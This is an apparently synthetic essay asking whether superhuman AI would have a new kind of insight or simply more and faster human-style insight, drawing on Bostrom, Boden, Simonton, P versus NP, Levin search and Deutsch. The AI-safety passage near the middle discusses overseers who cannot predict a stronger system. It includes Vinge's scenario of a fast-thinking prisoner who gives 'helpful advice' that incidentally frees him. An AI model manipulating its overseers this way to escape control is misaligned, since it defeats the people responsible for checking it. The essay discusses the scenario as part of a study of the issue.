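# Would Intelligence Beyond Human Level Bring a New Kind of Insight, or More and Faster Insight of the Human Kind?

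## What "a different kind of insight" could mean

Superintelligence is intelligence well above that of the best human minds in nearly every field. People who think machines could reach it disagree about whether it would bring science and mathematics a different kind of idea from ours, or the same kind sooner and across more fields. The famous move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, fits both descriptions. It broke the conventions of the game, and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls it in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) as something people had neither known about nor anticipated. But he also describes the learning behind it as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another.

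An *insight* is a new idea that solves a problem or explains something, together with the recognition that it does. Someone who wrote out every possible page of text would eventually write down a correct theory, but without some way of picking that page out from the rest, they would have had no insight. The *generator* is the part of a thinking process that proposes candidate ideas. *Validation*, or pruning, is the part that tests candidates by judgement, proof or experiment and discards those that fail. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses the same division in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) to explain why some creative work is hard for computers. She writes that a machine can combine stored concepts indefinitely, but it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are interesting. Whether insight involves anything more than generation and validation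 is disputed.

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Scientists also produce ideas of the second sort, so if a machine produces one, it takes a further argument to show that the idea is of a different kind.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished a faster mind from a stronger one in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a mind like ours that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than that, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". He plainly expected the answer no, although he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. The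 comparison illustrates the difference between speed and strength well, but as an argument about people it assumes the point in dispute, that a stronger mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more of them or organising them better improves it, and it does best on problems that divide into parts. A *quality superintelligence* thinks better rather than faster, and can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this last form to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a certain cognitive ability and those who lack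 it. He also holds that each form could eventually build the others, so all three can indirectly do the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

Of the three, only quality sounds like a different kind of insight, and it is also the hardest to define. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo that cites Bostrom's book, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition nearly repeats the word it is meant to explain. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, includes the words "in practice" in her summary of the chapter. Read literally, those words mean that a mind could qualify as a quality superintelligence without having a single idea that people could never reach.

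In the same post, *Superintelligence 5*, Grace doubts that these are separate forms and prefers to ask in what ways intelligence can be better. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, and a thinker can do the same things faster or do things that are better in themselves. Collective intelligence seems to her to be a means to one or the other. She suggests that a fast single mind could do at least as well as a comparable collective, because the collective has to split its task into parallel pieces and has the overhead of communication between them. To the objection that groups contain people with varied knowledge and approaches, she answers that one fast mind could take up varied approaches in turn. She also notes that speed has a natural scale, since someone who works ten times faster finds a fact in a tenth of the time, but it is unclear what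 ten times the quality would be.

More recent definitions do not remove the ambiguity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, characterise artificial superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". Enough copies of an AI system working together might meet that definition without any one of them having a new kind of thought. The report estimates that effective computing power (hardware, spending and better algorithms multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year. Another decade of such growth would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy that can run today, more copies could then run than there are people alive.

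### Four meanings of "different"

When someone says that a machine's insight is of a different kind, they may mean any of four things.

An idea is *out of reach in principle* if people could not produce it however much time, paper and help they had. Help includes other people and ordinary tools, but not a stronger reasoner that hands over the idea, because then nothing such a reasoner found would count as out of reach. We can only illustrate the human case by analogy, as with Vinge's dog, because any idea a person could give as an example is one that someone has already had or could borrow. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user DragonGod, one participant said that people solve problems chimpanzee society will never solve unless it evolves into something else, but doubted that a machine would stand in that relation to us.

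An idea is *out of reach in practice* if people could produce it in principle but not within any realistic time or effort. The same participant expected machines to deal quickly with problems that would take human mathematicians and scientists centuries. Protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, is a rough illustration. Hassabis (2026) reports in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. A person who worked out one structure a day would need almost 550,000 years to do them all, though a biologist can look at and use any one of them.

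An idea is *beyond human understanding* if people could not grasp it even with the best possible explanation, and it is a product of a *different process* if the way of thinking that led to it is one that people do not use. One old program illustrates both, with the roles of human and machine partly reversed. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, discusses a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter described in 1963. Its task was to prove that a triangle ABC with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has two equal angles at its base. The usual proof draws a line down the middle and compares the two halves. The program drew no line. It compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which is the same triangle with its letters in another order:

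- AB equals AC, and AC equals AB, because the problem says so.
- The angle at A is common to both.
- Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

The mathematician Pappus had given this elegant proof in the fourth century, and on paper the two versions are identical. But Pappus imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane, turning it over and laying it back in its own outline, while the program stored a triangle as a list of three letters and found the proof by brute search. The process was different, but people had known the result for some 1,600 years. Because the program had no way to represent a third dimension, it could not even express Pappus's idea, which was in that strict sense beyond its understanding. Those who think some ideas lie beyond human minds suspect that we are likewise unable to express those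 ideas in the terms we think in.

Other cases also fit some of the four meanings but not others. A copy of a human mind that ran a million times faster would get through a thousand years of thought in under nine hours. It might well return with ideas that are out of our reach in practice, but it would have found them by our own methods and could explain them to us. A design can also be easy to follow afterwards even though nobody would have thought of it. A team at the University of Sussex once used a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to designs and keeps the best, to evolve oscillator circuits in real hardware. To the team's amazement, one result was a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal of a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on the order in which the switches had been set and on a soldering iron plugged in on a neighbouring bench. Boden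 remarks that nobody who set out to build a radio would have considered either. But the team worked out how the circuit functioned once they had it. Although the circuit was hardly out of our reach in principle, it makes it easier to believe that an idea could be out of reach in principle and still be clear to us once somebody supplied it.

The reverse is also possible, though less obvious. People might produce an idea by narrowing an enormous number of candidates to one, then test it and recognise that it solves the problem, without any of them understanding why it works.

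These distinctions are useful in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People who oversee a system stronger than themselves would like to predict what it will do, follow its reasons and check its results. If its ideas are out of reach only in practice, the overseers could still follow and check them, given time, but could not predict them, since anyone who could foresee an idea in detail would already have had it. If its ideas are beyond human understanding, the overseers could not follow them either, and would have to rely on tests that do not require understanding, such as experiments or computer-verified proofs. If the system reaches its ideas by a different process, a result may be easy to check but give little hint of what the system will do next.

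Several participants in the discussion that DragonGod began thought the distinction mattered little here, because a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity would be just as dangerous whether its lead was one of kind or only of amount. Vinge had made a similar argument about speed alone. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of theirs. Within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This argument seems right about the size of the danger but is less convincing about remedies, because guards who can understand the advice can at least refuse to act on it until they have gone through it at their own pace.

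### A scale for sorting discoveries

How far an idea departs from earlier ideas is a separate question from how it relates to human minds. Boden's account of creativity provides a rough scale for that departure. She holds that new and valuable ideas arise in three ways.

*Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Examples are William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and the picture of the atom as a small solar system.

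*Exploration* takes place inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking whose rules, often unstated, determine what can belong to it. Chemists are exploring when they look for more molecules of a known family. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares this to leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map but that the driver had never noticed.

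*Transformation* changes the space itself by altering or dropping one of its rules. In the nineteenth century, the chemist August Kekulé, like his colleagues, took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, but benzene did not fit. He proposed that it was a ring. That change made aromatic chemistry thinkable, and chemists explored the new field for many years. Mathematicians similarly arrived at non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom.

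Boden says that nobody could have had such ideas before, meaning that the existing rules did not allow them. English grammar already allows a sentence that no one has ever spoken, but the chemistry of the time did not allow the benzene ring. Kekulé still thought of it, so even the top of Boden's scale is within human reach. A machine that transformed a science would have matched Kekulé, which would be remarkable, but that alone would not mean it had reached anything humans could not reach in principle.

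The scale also doesn't rank insights by worth. Boden points out that even the best scientists, including Crick and Watson, spend most of their time on exploration. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that he expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from connections between distant subjects. Making such connections is combination, the most ordinary of the three kinds, and a system with expert knowledge of every field might be far better at it than any person.

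We can also rank a machine's achievement too high if we look only at the result. From the 1970s onward, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a family of programs called BACON, which took experimental data and recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion, all of which had made their first discoverers famous. But the programmers had set BACON to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden counts this as exploration because she thinks the larger step was to ask whether mathematics describes such events at all, and the programmers had already taken that step.

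The border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Some theorists regard transformation as just exploration one level up, a search through possible rules. Boden replies that only transformation changes the initial rules, but she concedes that any rule change, however trivial, makes new things possible, so someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. The classification also depends on which space one has in mind. Move 37 was exploration within the rules of Go, as every legal move must be, but it was closer to transforming the conventions of professional play, under which a stone on the fifth line looked like a mistake. Hassabis describes it both ways in one essay. He writes that AlphaGo went beyond imitating experts and found entirely new strategies, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

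## The view that insight is generating ideas and discarding the bad ones

Some theorists say that Boden's transformation, a change of rules, is itself a search through possible rules. If they are right, perhaps all insight is search, in which a mind proposes candidate ideas and discards the ones that fail. On this view, a stronger mind would propose more and better candidates and spot failures more reliably, but it would still be doing what people already do.

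### From Bain and Poincaré to Babble and Prune

The account resembles Darwin's theory of evolution but is slightly older. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote in 1855 that invention depends so much on chance that the only hope is to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022) recounts that a family friend recommended Bain's book to Darwin while he was writing *On the Origin of Species*, and that Darwin bought it but never read it.

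The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a subtler version in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. He wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but there are infinitely many and most are of no interest. To create is to make the few useful ones. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote. He then qualified the word "choice", in lines that appear in Brain Pickings' *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor's Mind Works, 1908* (2012). The word suggests a shopper looking over samples one at a time, but a lifetime would be too short to look over every combination. He thought that sterile combinations never come to the inventor's mind because an unconscious part of it, which he called the subliminal self, has already sorted them out. In a passage that The Marginalian (2013) quotes, he held that the subliminal self "knows how to choose, to divine"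 better than the conscious self does. If he was right, most of the choosing happens before what we would ordinarily call testing.

Jacques Hadamard, also a mathematician, took up Poincaré's account in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Simonton quotes a remark from that book by the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and another to recognise which of them matter. The chemist Linus Pauling told a student to "have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones". The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that scientists guess at theories, rather than deriving them from observations, and then try to show that their guesses are wrong. Popper was more concerned with what makes a theory scientific than with how people think of one, but he described the same two steps.

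In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on generating ideas and discarding the bad ones, a process he called *blind variation and selective retention*. A variation is a trial idea. It is blind if the thinker cannot tell beforehand whether it will work, and the thinker retains it if it passes the test. Campbell acknowledged that people have many shortcuts that spare them a blind search, but he thought that each shortcut contains knowledge gained from an earlier one. He added that shortcuts still involve blind trials at some level, as when someone tries out a route in imagination instead of on foot.

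Simonton has defended and revised this theory since the mid-1980s. He now counts some of his own earlier work among its troubles, because he had called the theory Darwinian and had equated "blind" with "random", and Campbell had done neither. In his current version every candidate idea has three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start.
- *u* is how useful it finally proves to be.
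- *v* is how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand.

The creativity of the idea is then (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising. An idea that is unlikely to come to mind (*p* = 0.1), proves very useful (*u* = 0.9) and started as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Simonton calls the opposite quality sightedness and defines it as *p* × *u* × *v*. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula thinks of it at once, knows that it will work and is right, so the idea has a sightedness of 1 and a creativity of 0. James Watson was in between when he used molecular models to find out how the four DNA bases line up inside the double helix. He knew that one of four possible arrangements had to work, so *v* for each was about a quarter.

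In January 2018, a user of the internet forum LessWrong called alkjash described thinking in the same way, as "Babble" followed by "Prune". The forum's entry on *Babble and Prune* gives "Artist and Critic" and "Generator and Discriminator" as other names. For example, a Scrabble player who holds the letters JRKAXN and sees an open M on the board runs through MAJR, MRAJ, MARN and MARX before stopping at MARK. *More Babble* compares this process to an occasionally restarted random walk on a network of associated words and ideas. A follow-up post, *Prune* (alkjash, 2018), divides pruning into a series of gates, the first between unconscious and conscious thought, the next between thought and speech, and another between speech and writing. If the first gate stops 99% of what arrives, the later ones have almost nothing to work on. Alkjash advises loosening the gates one at a time.

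The essayist Gwern then turned the account into a design for a machine. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) proposes a loop that would run in the background of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and write more of it:

1. The system draws two pieces of knowledge at random from its memory.
2. A generator model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
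3. A critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Anything that scores well goes back into memory, where the system can pair it with something else.

Gwern argues that combining two items at a time is enough, because a stored pair can later be combined with a third item. Almost all pairs produce nothing useful, and Gwern roughly estimates that the process would cost at most twenty times as much as ordinary use. Gwern wrote the essay to explain why language models had never made a breakthrough. The AI proofs of 2026 have made that premise out of date, but the design doesn't depend on it.

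In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke describes building a rough version of the loop. The models tended to produce vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, they might propose touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining what that would be. The results improved when he restricted the inputs to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem. He also found that he could not tell good ideas from bad ones in a field he did not know. The program eventually produced a few promising ideas that he had not thought of. This is modest evidence, because he was the only judge, and a specialist may already know an idea that is new to someone else.

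### The argument in steps

Describing insight in this way does not yet tell us anything about minds stronger than ours. To get there, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Every insight consists of generating candidate ideas and validating them, and requires nothing else.
2. Human insight works in this way.
3. The insight of a stronger reasoner would work in this way too.
4. So a stronger reasoner can differ from people only by generating more or better candidates and by validating them faster or more accurately.
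5. Doing more of both, or doing both better, is a difference of amount and not of kind.
6. Therefore the insights of a stronger reasoner are of the same kind as ours, though it may have more of them and have them sooner.

Step 1 nearly follows from defining insight as a new idea together with the recognition that it works, since the idea has to come from somewhere and something has to recognise that it works. Steps 2 to 4 follow fairly easily. The argument depends mainly on the assumption in step 5 that better candidates differ from worse ones only in degree. Whether that is right depends on what makes candidates better.

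In *Opinion 76*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2006) comes close to accepting the whole argument. He writes that creativity is nothing but a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that nature programmed into people. He predicts that once computers learn to use such rules, humans will lose their remaining "tiny edge" and automated creativity will surpass ours.

### An idea that takes ten right choices

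A small calculation shows how much can depend on the generator. Suppose an idea requires ten choices, each from 20 options with only one of them right, and the thinker finds out only whether the whole idea works. There are 20^10 combinations, or about 10^13. A thinker who picks every option at random needs about that many tries on average.

A generator that picks the right option half the time gets all ten right with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so it needs 1,024 tries on average. The guesser needs ten billion (10^10) times as many tries, even though the generator is only ten times as likely to be right at any single choice, because the advantage multiplies with each choice.

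Validation is rarely perfect, so suppose that the validator always passes the right idea but also passes 1% of the wrong ones.

| | Blind guesser | Skilled generator |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tries | about 10^13 | 1,024 |
| Time at one try a second | about 325,000 years | 17 minutes |
| Wrong ideas that pass | about 100 billion | about 10 |

The skilled thinker ends up with about eleven ideas, one of which is right, and can go over each of them again. The blind guesser also has the right idea, but along with a hundred billion wrong ones, which is hardly better than writing out every possible page of text. To be left with only ten wrong ideas, the guesser would need a validator that passes just one wrong idea in a trillion.

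Speed can make up for a poor generator, but only on short problems. A machine that made a billion blind guesses a second and checked them perfectly would find the right combination of ten choices in about three hours. With twenty choices, it would need more than three billion years, while the skilled generator would need about a million tries. In Bostrom's terms, a speed superintelligence with a blind generator would soon fall behind a much slower mind that guesses well.

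The skilled generator's advantage also depends on how much the validator reveals. If the thinker could check each choice separately, the blind guesser would try options for one choice until one passed, then move on to the next. This would take about 105 tries in all, compared with about 20 for the skilled generator, whose advantage would shrink from a factor of ten billion to a factor of five. Few real problems allow this. A computer that checks proofs can confirm that every line follows from the lines before it, but a valid line may still not help prove the theorem.

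### Why checking can be easier than finding

Generating ideas and discarding the bad ones is worthwhile only if recognising a good idea takes less effort than producing one directly. Gwern gives the example of a pun, which is easier to laugh at than to make. Yates, in *On the Mathematical Problem of Human Creativity*, describes a jigsaw puzzle of clear blue sky. Trying all the combinations of pieces would take an extraordinarily long time, but anyone can easily check the finished puzzle.

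Computer scientists make this contrast precise. *P* is the class of problems that a program can solve efficiently, and *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check efficiently. "Efficiently" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the field's central open question is whether the reverse is true. *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Avi Wigderson, 2009) informally translates this question as "Can creativity be automated?"

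He first points out that people can often recognise what they are looking for. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but only a couple of years to verify Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof. If Wiles had written it in a fully formal language, perhaps in 20,000 pages, a simple program could have checked it in a second. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces billions of particle collisions a second, and fewer than one in a million give physicists new information. To write the software that picks out those few, people had to specify in advance what new knowledge would look like.

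If P equalled NP, and the method for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a short program could take any mathematical statement and a page limit and quickly produce a proof within that limit, provided one existed. Wigderson shows that an efficient method for packing suitcases of given sizes into the trunk of a car would be enough. A program could translate the search for a proof into a set of suitcases, pack them by that method, and translate the arrangement back into the proof. An efficient method for any one of thousands of other problems would also be enough. People have looked for such methods for decades without success, which is the practical reason most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

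The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Reasons to believe* (2006) that if P equalled NP, creative leaps would have no special value and "everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss". A commenter on the post replies that this applies only to creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, such as proofs and concise theories that fit a set of observations. The commenter admits that Mozart's kind of creativity is harder to include.

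Zeilberger objected to Wigderson's translation. He believes that P and NP differ but that computers will still be more creative than people, so he sees no reason to tie the two questions together. A blog post in response, *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), agrees that algorithms can be creative but says he misread the argument, which is that creating something good seems to take far more effort than appreciating it, for algorithms as much as for people.

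This reply seems right, and it partly supports the decomposition argument. If P and NP differ, then no reasoner, however strong, has an efficient method for every problem whose solutions it can check. It has to rely on guesses that suit particular problems, as people do, but its guesses need not resemble ours. The result would also apply to whole families of problems as they grow larger, not to a single conjecture, so any given discovery might still be easy for a mind that started from the right place.

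### Searching through every possible program

There is a method that carries generating and validating to the extreme. The computer scientist Leonid Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, looks back on a search procedure that he published in the early 1970s. It works on any problem whose solutions a program can check, and it needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. List all possible programs, starting with the shortest.
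2. Run them all a little at a time, and halve a program's share of the time for every extra bit of its length.
3. Check whatever each program produces, and stop at the first output that passes.

If some program of *l* bits can find and check the solution in time *t*, Levin's search will succeed within about 2^(*l*+1) × *t*. The factor 2^(*l*+1) depends on the program's length but not on the problem's size, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

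The constant can be very large. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, brings a factor of more than 10^30. A calculation that takes one second could then take the search trillions of times the age of the universe. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* calls the constant "ridiculously large" in most cases, but mentions that Marcus Hutter found a version in which it is only 5. Hutter's version also adds a fixed amount of time, which can be enormous.

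Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people can prove Fermat's theorem. He infers that we must have an efficient and fairly universal built-in way of guessing. He measures the difficulty of finding a solution as the length of the program that produces it plus the logarithm of its running time, so each unnecessary bit in the program doubles the search time.

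In the ten-choices example, naming one option out of 20 ten times takes about 43 bits. With a generator that is right half the time, each right option takes only one bit, so the whole idea takes ten. The 33-bit difference corresponds to the factor of ten billion. A good generator is, in effect, a language in which good ideas have short descriptions. Levin suspects that people share such a language because we broadly agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, though he admits this is only a feeling.

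If he is right, a mind with a different built-in language would have short expressions for different ideas. That mind and a human mathematician could in principle each find whatever the other finds by searching through everything, but in any realistic time they might find very different theorems.

### Whether the account explains anything

A theory that fits every possible case explains very little. The psychologist Robert Sternberg called blind variation and selective retention a "conventional religious faith" rather than a scientific theory, and Simonton's definitions make that charge harder to answer. If a creative idea must be surprising, and an idea is blind when the thinker does not know its usefulness in advance, then creative ideas are blind by definition. Simonton concedes that this looks like a tautology. He also lists nineteen processes that can supply blind variations, including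 heuristic search, mind wandering, serendipity and even insight itself.

Simonton answers that the theory still makes predictions that could turn out false. If people cannot tell in advance which ideas will work, they should produce many useless ones on the way to a good one. The best idea should also come at no particular point in the sequence, so thinkers should sometimes return to one they had put aside. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both patterns. Simonton says the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people generally got their best ideas on the first try.

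This is a fair test, but single cases cannot settle the question, and in 2022 he was still calling for a large sample of well-documented ones. Notebooks and sketches also don't record any sorting done before the first mark on paper, and Poincaré thought most of the sorting happened then. A defender of the view could always explain a perfect first attempt by unconscious trials that left no trace.

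Other critics deny that human variation is blind, because experts direct their guesses. Simonton replies that blind does not mean random, and that an idea can be both guided and blind. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, for example, scores 0.25 on both creativity and sightedness. Expertise takes a thinker to the edge of what is known, and beyond that edge mistakes are unavoidable. He adds that expertise plays a larger part in physics than in the arts, which makes guidance especially important for scientific insight.

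The reply preserves the claim that idea generation is "blind", but the claim then explains little. In the ten-choices example, the skilled generator is right once in 1,024 tries, so the thinker knows almost nothing about whether a given candidate will work. If we set *v* as Simonton does for Watson's four arrangements, it is about 0.001 for the skilled thinker and about 10^-13 for the guesser. Both count as almost completely blind, yet the skilled thinker is ten billion times as productive. Even if every human discovery were blind in this sense, we would still not know what separates a good generator from a hopeless one.

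Several LessWrong users also noticed that much of the selection happens while ideas are being generated. One commenter on *More Babble* suggested that skills learned in pruning gradually become part of the babble, so that advanced babble already contains structured arguments. Another argued that there are far too many possible ideas for chance to hit on reasonable ones, so some kind of pattern matching must guide the search. In *The Trouble With Babbles*, DirectedEvolution (2020) discussed an exercise in which people list 50 ways of getting a golf ball to the moon. People can fill the list with variations on jumping there, such as in rocket boots, from a high platform, from a ladder or from a human pyramid, but anyone who rules out more jumping ideas has started to prune. So there is no fixed border between generation and validation, and people who get better at judging ideas may soon stop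 generating the bad ones.

Campbell answered this with his claim about shortcuts. If earlier trial and error produced all of a skilled generator's knowledge, then blind variation still explains the skill, though indirectly. This history is fairly plausible, since evolution, schooling and practice all work partly by discarding what fails. But the generator's knowledge then depends on which trials produced it, and a machine that learned from billions of attempts at problems no person has worked on would have a different set of shortcuts from any person's.

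Another commenter on *More Babble* thought that the model does not cover the efficient testing of deep hypotheses. Finding the one experiment that would decide between ten rival theories is creative work, but it belongs to validation, which the model tends to treat as the easy half. A defender can reply that scientists also generate and discard possible experiments. That is probably true, but it is another example of how the model can be made to fit any case.

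### The same form with different content and reach

The same process can produce different kinds of thing, as variation and selection produced both bacteria and brains. A mind with a better generator and a better validator of ideas may therefore differ from ours in more than amount. Two minds may both propose ideas and discard the bad ones, but what they propose depends on the concepts they have and on which combinations come to them easily. Simonton mentions the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse on others. The problems that science actually poses are a small and orderly selection, so one mind could still be better than another at all of them, but only by making assumptions that fit those problems, and these assumptions could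 differ from ours.

Success also depends on reach, the range of options a thinker can generate. Both thinkers in the ten-choices example had the right options on their lists. A thinker missing the right option for even one choice could not succeed, even with more time and a perfect validator. Chemists before Kekulé could have proposed strings of carbon atoms for benzene indefinitely without finding the ring. Gelernter's geometry program could have generated and tested forever without lifting a triangle out of the plane. Kekulé may have found the ring by searching one level up, among possible shapes, but that leaves open which shapes and levels a given mind can represent.

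An idea that human thinkers would hit on once in 10^13 tries is out of reach in practice, while one they have no chance of generating is out of reach in principle. If a machine with a better generator found the first kind of idea next week, people could take it up and might wonder why nobody had thought of it. The two kinds can look the same to an observer for a very long time, which is why researchers who want to know what a language model can do sometimes give it hundreds of attempts at one problem.

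The argument is more convincing about process. Anyone who expects superhuman insight to come from a faculty with no human counterpart should be able to name something that is neither proposing nor testing, and it is hard to think of a candidate. But Levin's search also proposes and tests, and it does so by working through all possible programs, which no mathematician would recognise as thinking. A description that covers both Levin's search and Poincaré is too broad to help people overseeing a machine predict how it will approach a problem. It would also fit a reasoner whose proofs only a computer could follow.

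An intelligence might be better than humans at both generating ideas and discarding the bad ones. If every workable idea has some chance, however small, of occurring to a human, then such an intelligence would have no insights that humans could not reach in principle, and in that sense its insight would be of the same kind as ours. But the claim that every workable idea could occur to a human is a substantial one, and it does not follow from the fact that we think by generating ideas and discarding the bad ones.

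## The view that human minds could reach the same insights given time and numbers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are *universal explainers*, able in principle to explain anything that any mind can explain. If he is right, another mind might think faster than ours or hold more in memory, but the range of things it could explain would be the same.

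In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, LessWrong users discuss a passage in which Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no tool could supply, then Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers this no better than appealing to the supernatural, as the myth of Persephone does.

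Deutsch repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*, where he distinguished hardware from software. He said that brains can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He admitted that those limits matter. For example, nobody could solve some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, in the age of the universe. But if somebody built a computer that thought faster than a brain, he said, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that some abilities need special hardware. Suppose mathematical insight depended on one small part of the brain, and somebody was born without it. That part would only have exchanged electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals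 could replace it.

The software half of the argument is more speculative. Deutsch guesses that the ability to create explanations arrives in a single jump. In his view, humans have made that jump, and any true AI would have to make it too and would then be a person with the same range as humans. He allows that there might be intermediate levels but knows of no plausible argument for them.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove this theory wrong, but he thinks that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Logicians have explained why undecidable propositions can be neither proved nor disproved, but Deutsch doubts that even these would put physics beyond our understanding. If a law of nature contained a function *f* whose values nobody could compute, physicists would still write *f*(*x*) and study the properties of *f*, though they could make fewer predictions.

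It is fair to demand this of someone who merely asserts a limit, but doing so does not show that there are no limits. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that we could not think of an idea that was beyond us, so we have no way of knowing that we are universal explainers. The comparison with the supernatural also does not address Rees's suggestion that other beings might understand things we cannot. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch can rule out a similar gap between us and some other mind only by assuming that there is just one jump to make, and he calls that assumption a guess.

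### A threshold with nothing above it

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that minds reach general intelligence in a single jump, by crossing a threshold like Turing-completeness. A computing system is *Turing-complete* if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Quite simple machines meet this standard, and all machines that meet it differ only in speed and memory. Ruthenis's argument is that the world is much larger than any mind in it, so a mind has to work with summaries, and it can't know beforehand what the next useful summary will look like. The rules of chemistry differ from those of particle physics, and the rules of geopolitics differ from both. A mind that can handle all of them must be able to model more or less anything, and human minds evidently can handle them. Some systems may be too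 complicated to hold in one head, but Ruthenis regards this as a limit on how much a mind can hold at once, which pen and paper can ease.

Minds above the threshold can still differ in processing power, working memory and how skilfully they use their general reasoning. Ruthenis expects a machine that crosses the threshold to become very dangerous soon afterwards.

The argument from pencil and paper is stronger than its defenders usually make it. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out Levin's search by hand, running every possible program a little at a time and checking what comes out. Nobody would have to tell them which program to run, so no stronger reasoner would be supplying the answer. If a machine can prove a theorem, some program prints the proof, and the person would eventually run that program, check its output line by line and know that it was a proof. People could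 therefore, in principle, prove any theorem a machine can, given endless patience and enough double-checking to catch their slips.

This conclusion is sound but establishes little. A home computer from the 1980s with an unlimited supply of disks could carry out the same search, and nobody would credit it with Einstein's capacity for insight. The search also needs a mechanical test for success. Proofs have one, but nobody has written a program that can tell whether a theory really explains something. Even running one known program by hand can take far too long to be practical. If a language model does a trillion arithmetic operations per word, a clerk doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per word.

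The clerk would also learn very little from the work. One LessWrong commenter cites A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function that has a short definition but far too many digits to write down. With an infinite notebook the commenter could probably compute it, but would have no idea what to make of the result. On this account, understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world, forming opinions about it and being able to rework it in other ways. People can do this with many things they have never computed.

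Another commenter applies the point to Einstein's pencil, which made him cleverer because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. If they had stayed on the paper, any understanding would have belonged to Einstein and the paper together. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a similar case. A man who speaks only English follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers may be perfect, but he doesn't understand them.

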